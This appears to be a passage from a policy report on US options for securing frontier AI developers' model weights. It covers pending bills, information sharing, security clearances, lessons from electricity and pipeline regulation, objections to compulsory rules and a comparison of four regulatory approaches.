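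The bill is much weaker on the developer's own security. A new board at NIST would recommend security measures and ways to assess the risk from employees, and the NSA would give developers guidance based on its tests. A developer would face the daily fine while it had a model on sale without the NSA's guidance, but the bill calls the guidance voluntary, so a developer would apparently have to obtain it and could then ignore it. The duty to give access begins only when a company prepares to put a model on the market, so, like the EU's AI Act, it could miss models kept for internal research.

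Other bills would add narrower duties or guidance:

- Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. It would make developers publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.
- Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October bill that would have NIST help developers to counter distillation.
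- A House bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security of model weights, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.
- The FRONTIER Act would set federal rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, says it would displace California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

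A GAO audit could be useful because no outsider has published a full inspection of how the companies protect their model weights, but it would not oblige anyone to fix what the auditors found.

The table shows how far the main proposals are known to have got.

| Proposal | Main change | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI sector | Lead agency, shared intelligence, later standards | Recommendation to the president and Congress |
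| AI data centres as a sector | Reporting and minimum standards for large sites | Recommendation to the president and Congress |
| Warner's June bill (S. 4728) | New plans for the 16 existing sectors | In a Senate committee at the end of June |
| Warner's July bill (S. 5061) | NSA access before release, voluntary security guidance | Introduced, with no further step by the end of August |
| SAFE AI Act | Published and enforceable safety frameworks | Outline published in November |
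| Distillation bill | Guidance from NIST | Announced in October |

The two Senate entries come from LegiList's *S 4728* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Sharing warnings, intelligence and vetting

Other critical sectors have information sharing and analysis centres, which collect warnings from members and pass them on, usually without naming the victim. When attackers probed METR in May 2026, a centre for AI companies could have sent the attackers' internet addresses and methods to other testers the same day. The Trump administration proposed such a centre in July 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, officials were still discussing "the best approach" some time before July 2026.

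Companies can exchange warnings without a centre, and several of the largest developers agreed in 2025 to do so through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But their lawyers may hesitate to let them share information about attacks with competitors without legal protection. A 2015 law provided that protection, but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026. Political objections to CISA helped delay a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House draft described in that article would extend the law to 2035.

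In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI to replace the abolished framework for confidential talks. Matt Hayden, a former department official, told Johnson that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings quickly and add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore add an AI developer or tester to the information technology sector without waiting for a 17th sector to be created, and could probably offer it most of the same services.

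Intelligence and vetting are harder to provide. Warner's July bill would have the government sponsor Top Secret clearances for members of the NIST board, including outside experts and people from AI companies. This could let a few senior people receive classified warnings, but the engineers who protect the model weights would still lack clearances.

The United States already clears staff and approves secure rooms at private companies that hold classified contracts. A developer can use this system for its classified work but not for a commercial model. If the system also covered the weights of commercial models, the government could run background checks that developers can't run themselves. However, only American citizens can normally hold these clearances, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. Requiring clearances only for the few people who can copy weights would be much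 less disruptive than clearing a whole research team.

Work on secure data centres is also at an early stage. The administration's 2025 AI plan called for high-security data-centre standards for military and intelligence work, but the American Security Project wrote in June 2026 that these had yet to appear. A developer that wants such standards to protect its commercial models would have to wait longer or write its own.

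### How designation could lead to better security

If the president created an AI sector, officials would first have to decide which companies and systems belonged to it. A list limited to frontier developers would omit the contractors and testers through which outsiders have already gained access. But if officials included every company that sells an AI product, the list would be of little use to CISA in deciding whom to help first.

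The lead agency would then need enough staff who understood the industry. CISA has lost more than a thousand staff, including many of its experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At a hearing in November, a senator also cited a $385 million budget cut, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). The nominee to lead the agency declined to comment on its condition. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise on AI threats.

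Andersen has insisted that CISA is ready. The agency is hiring again, but *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) quotes him as wanting people who "can pivot from day to day". Hiring generalists makes sense for an agency with too few staff, but they would be less suited to advising on enclaves and model weights. The White House also left CISA out of its public discussions of a new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), published in November. Hayden expects agencies to fight over who leads on AI security, because Commerce and the Treasury have had larger roles in AI policy.

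Even a well-staffed agency can impose requirements on companies only if a law gives it that power. Several sectors have no such law, although the American Security Project writes that lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements. A presidential memorandum can direct federal agencies, but it can't give them new powers over private companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that designating AI companies as critical infrastructure would bring them under CIRCIA's reporting rules. This may add little, because those rules would probably cover large developers anyway and still exempt most testers. Designation may also fail to bring companies under the rules, because CIRCIA, passed in 2022, defines its sectors by a 2013 presidential directive that a 2024 memorandum has since replaced. A court might decide that the act does not cover a sector the president added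 later.

A sector designated as critical infrastructure can go a long time without binding rules on its defences, as telecommunications has. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senators Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in response to the Salt Typhoon intrusions in September 2026, nearly two years after the intrusions became public. The bill would create a group of officials and companies to write voluntary best practices.

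Finally, a company has to fix the weaknesses that an attacker would use. Free government scans can find outdated software on a company's known internet addresses, but they would probably have missed the METR researcher's personal server. Binding rules can leave the same gaps if, like METR's earlier certification, they don't test what staff do.

### What happened in electricity and pipelines

American electricity companies had voluntary standards before they had compulsory ones, so their history shows what binding rules can add. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overgrown trees and a software fault helped to cause the blackout, which was not an attack. Two years later Congress let a federal regulator enforce reliability standards that an industry body called NERC would draft, including standards on cyber security. The regulator approved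 the first eight cyber security standards in January 2008, and most companies had until 2010 to comply fully, about five years after the law and seven after the blackout.

The first version also let each company decide which of its own assets were critical, and a company that found none avoided most of the duties. In 2009 NERC's security chief reported that only 31% of the companies surveyed had identified at least one. Among the owners and operators of power stations, the figure was 29%. Fixed criteria took effect only in July 2016, nearly eleven years after the law. An AI law that let each developer decide whether its models were dangerous would have the same weakness.

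The rules made companies name a responsible executive, control access to important systems, train staff and keep records for auditors. In 2019 NERC fined one group of companies $10 million for 127 violations, which shows that the rules had some force but that a large company could still break them many times.

It is harder to say whether the rules kept foreign states out. No state is known to have caused an American blackout by hacking, but an attacker saving its access for a war would not have caused one yet. The American Security Project reports that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The federal standards mostly leave out local distribution networks, so this case is better evidence of the limits of their reach than of how well they work.

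Insiders remain a problem in the part of the industry that the standards do cover. In January 2026 NERC rated the insider threat at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact, the highest in its assessment.

Pipelines got binding rules much faster. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers with ransomware, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on voluntary guidelines until then. It issued a compulsory directive about three weeks after the attack and a stricter one in July.

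The TSA could act so quickly because Congress had given it the power to do so in 2001, but the agency had done little to prepare. In 2018 the GAO found that the TSA's pipeline security branch had at one point employed only one person. Pipeline companies complained that the July directive was too prescriptive, and a year later the TSA replaced much of the detail with results the companies had to achieve. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

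If Congress passed an AI security law in 2027 and implementation took as long as it did for the electricity rules, developers would not fully comply until about 2032. The pipeline case suggests a faster approach, in which Congress gives the regulator authority early and the regulator prepares its first orders before a disaster. Even then, secure chips and buildings would take more than three weeks to produce.

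Regulating frontier AI developers is harder in one respect than the comparison with electricity companies suggests. Many electricity companies are local monopolies and can recover approved security costs from their customers. A frontier developer has more reason to resist the rules because it competes with companies abroad that may not have the same duties.

### Objections and replies

Critics of compulsory security worry first about the expense. The American Security Project estimates that AI data centres need at least $2 billion of extra physical and cyber defences by 2030, a small sum next to the $500 billion of extra investment in computing that it also recommends. But its only cited source for the $2 billion is a property adviser's guide to data-centre costs, and the estimate leaves out losses from slower research, which may be larger. Applying the strictest measures only to the most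 capable models would limit those losses.

Such rules could also give large companies an advantage over smaller ones. A $50 million security programme would cost 10% of annual revenue for a developer that earned $500 million, but only 0.5% for one that earned $10 billion. Exempting the smaller company would be fairer but would make it the easiest place to steal a dangerous model. It would be better to exempt small companies from paperwork and let them rent space in a secure facility, while still requiring them to protect their models.

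Designation alone requires little, so joining a sector would probably be a small burden for a tester with fifty staff. Binding duties would be a larger one, but they could depend on what the tester holds. A tester that worked only on the developer's machines would need training and careful vetting but no secure data centre of its own.

A more fundamental objection is that a government that calls a private model critical may want to decide how the company uses it. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) makes this connection when it discusses Anthropic's dispute with the US government over limits on military and surveillance uses, which Anthropic saw as responsible product rules and officials saw as a possible weakness in their supply. The proposals give this worry some basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists easier use of the Defense Production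 Act, which lets the president direct private production, as a benefit of designation. A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it thought could cause catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it did not need to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector to do so. Rejecting designation would therefore not protect companies from government control. A law could protect them better by stating that its security duties give officials no say over research topics, published findings or lawful uses of a model.

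Secrecy could make independent testing less useful. Warner's July bill would let the NSA limit what researchers publish from its test facility, to protect classified and proprietary information. Some limits are necessary, since a report might explain how to break into a hospital's systems, but a developer could describe an embarrassing result as proprietary. In 2020 the electricity regulators stopped publishing details of companies that broke the cyber security standards, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the standards worked. Publishing results after a fixed delay, unless an independent reviewer objected, would allow time to fix flaws without hiding failures permanently.

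Whistleblowers are another source of independent evidence, and former employees gave some of the earliest public warnings about OpenAI's security. The forum post on the FRONTIER Act criticises the bill for leaving out whistleblower protections that an earlier proposal included.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, doubts that detailed rules can keep up. At the hearing on 2 December he asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. The electricity standards took longer than that, which supports his point. However, the kinds of attacker change more slowly than the software they attack. A law could require defences that stop a criminal syndicate or a routine state operation, and it could leave the methods to a regulator, which could update them each year. The TSA made a similar change to its pipeline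 rules within a year.

Burlison also wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the same hearing that existing law could already require operators to take reasonable care, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive AI products. That might work well against a company that lied about its security, but such cases usually come after the harm, and a court can't get stolen weights back. The laws against hacking do even less to deter a foreign intelligence officer whom no American court is likely to try.

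Andersen's preference for protecting crown jewels suggests a cheaper plan that covers only a few models and sites. This is probably the right priority for expensive measures such as shielded rooms. The plan would fail if officials drew the boundary around a building, because the researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026 started from a public help forum. The boundary has to include every account, supplier and tester with a route to the model.

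The AI industry could write the standards itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. NERC, which writes standards for the electricity industry, works in much the same way. Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries and change its rules faster than Congress could. But companies might write lenient rules for themselves, as electricity companies did when their first standards let most of them decide that they owned nothing critical.

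### Four options compared

The proposals combine four basic approaches, which differ most in whom they reach and which attackers they would stop.

| Option | Whom it reaches | Attackers it addresses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Any company that wants to take part, including testers | Those the members choose to share warnings about, including states | Staff time and public money for free services |
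| Sector designation | Everyone within the official definition | None by itself, though it may bring warnings about states | Little for companies, but more staff for the lead agency |
| Designation of critical suppliers | Companies that essential services depend on | Mainly criminals and saboteurs who could disrupt those services | Audits and stronger defences at each supplier |
| Security duties tied to model capability | Developers of the most capable models, and testers if the law covers everyone who holds one | Whichever class the law names, up to routine or even top-priority state operations | The highest per company, including slower research |

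Voluntary cooperation is the quickest proposal to start and the best way to reach small testers, and it could continue alongside any of the other proposals. Its weakness is that a company can receive warnings and still decide that better defences would slow it down too much.

Designating critical suppliers, as Britain plans to do, is a good way to address the risk that a hospital or bank will lose a service it relies on, but it does little to prevent theft. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector could in principle cover both risks, but the United States would need a further law before the government could compel companies to address either.

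Only duties based on what a model can do directly address the theft of a model from a developer with few customers. These duties could require SL3 for models that give serious help with hacking, and SL4 for models that could do much of a developer's research. They would have to apply from the start of training, as California's law does, to cover unreleased models. Independent assessors would also have to measure capability and test the defences, or companies could avoid the duties by underestimating what their models can do.

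This option would be expensive for each developer, but it would apply to only a few companies at first. Extending the duty to anyone who holds a copy of the weights would also cover some testers. Even then, the duty would not protect a data supplier's instructions or a training method that a researcher explains at a conference. Voluntary help and careful contracts remain more practical for protecting those.
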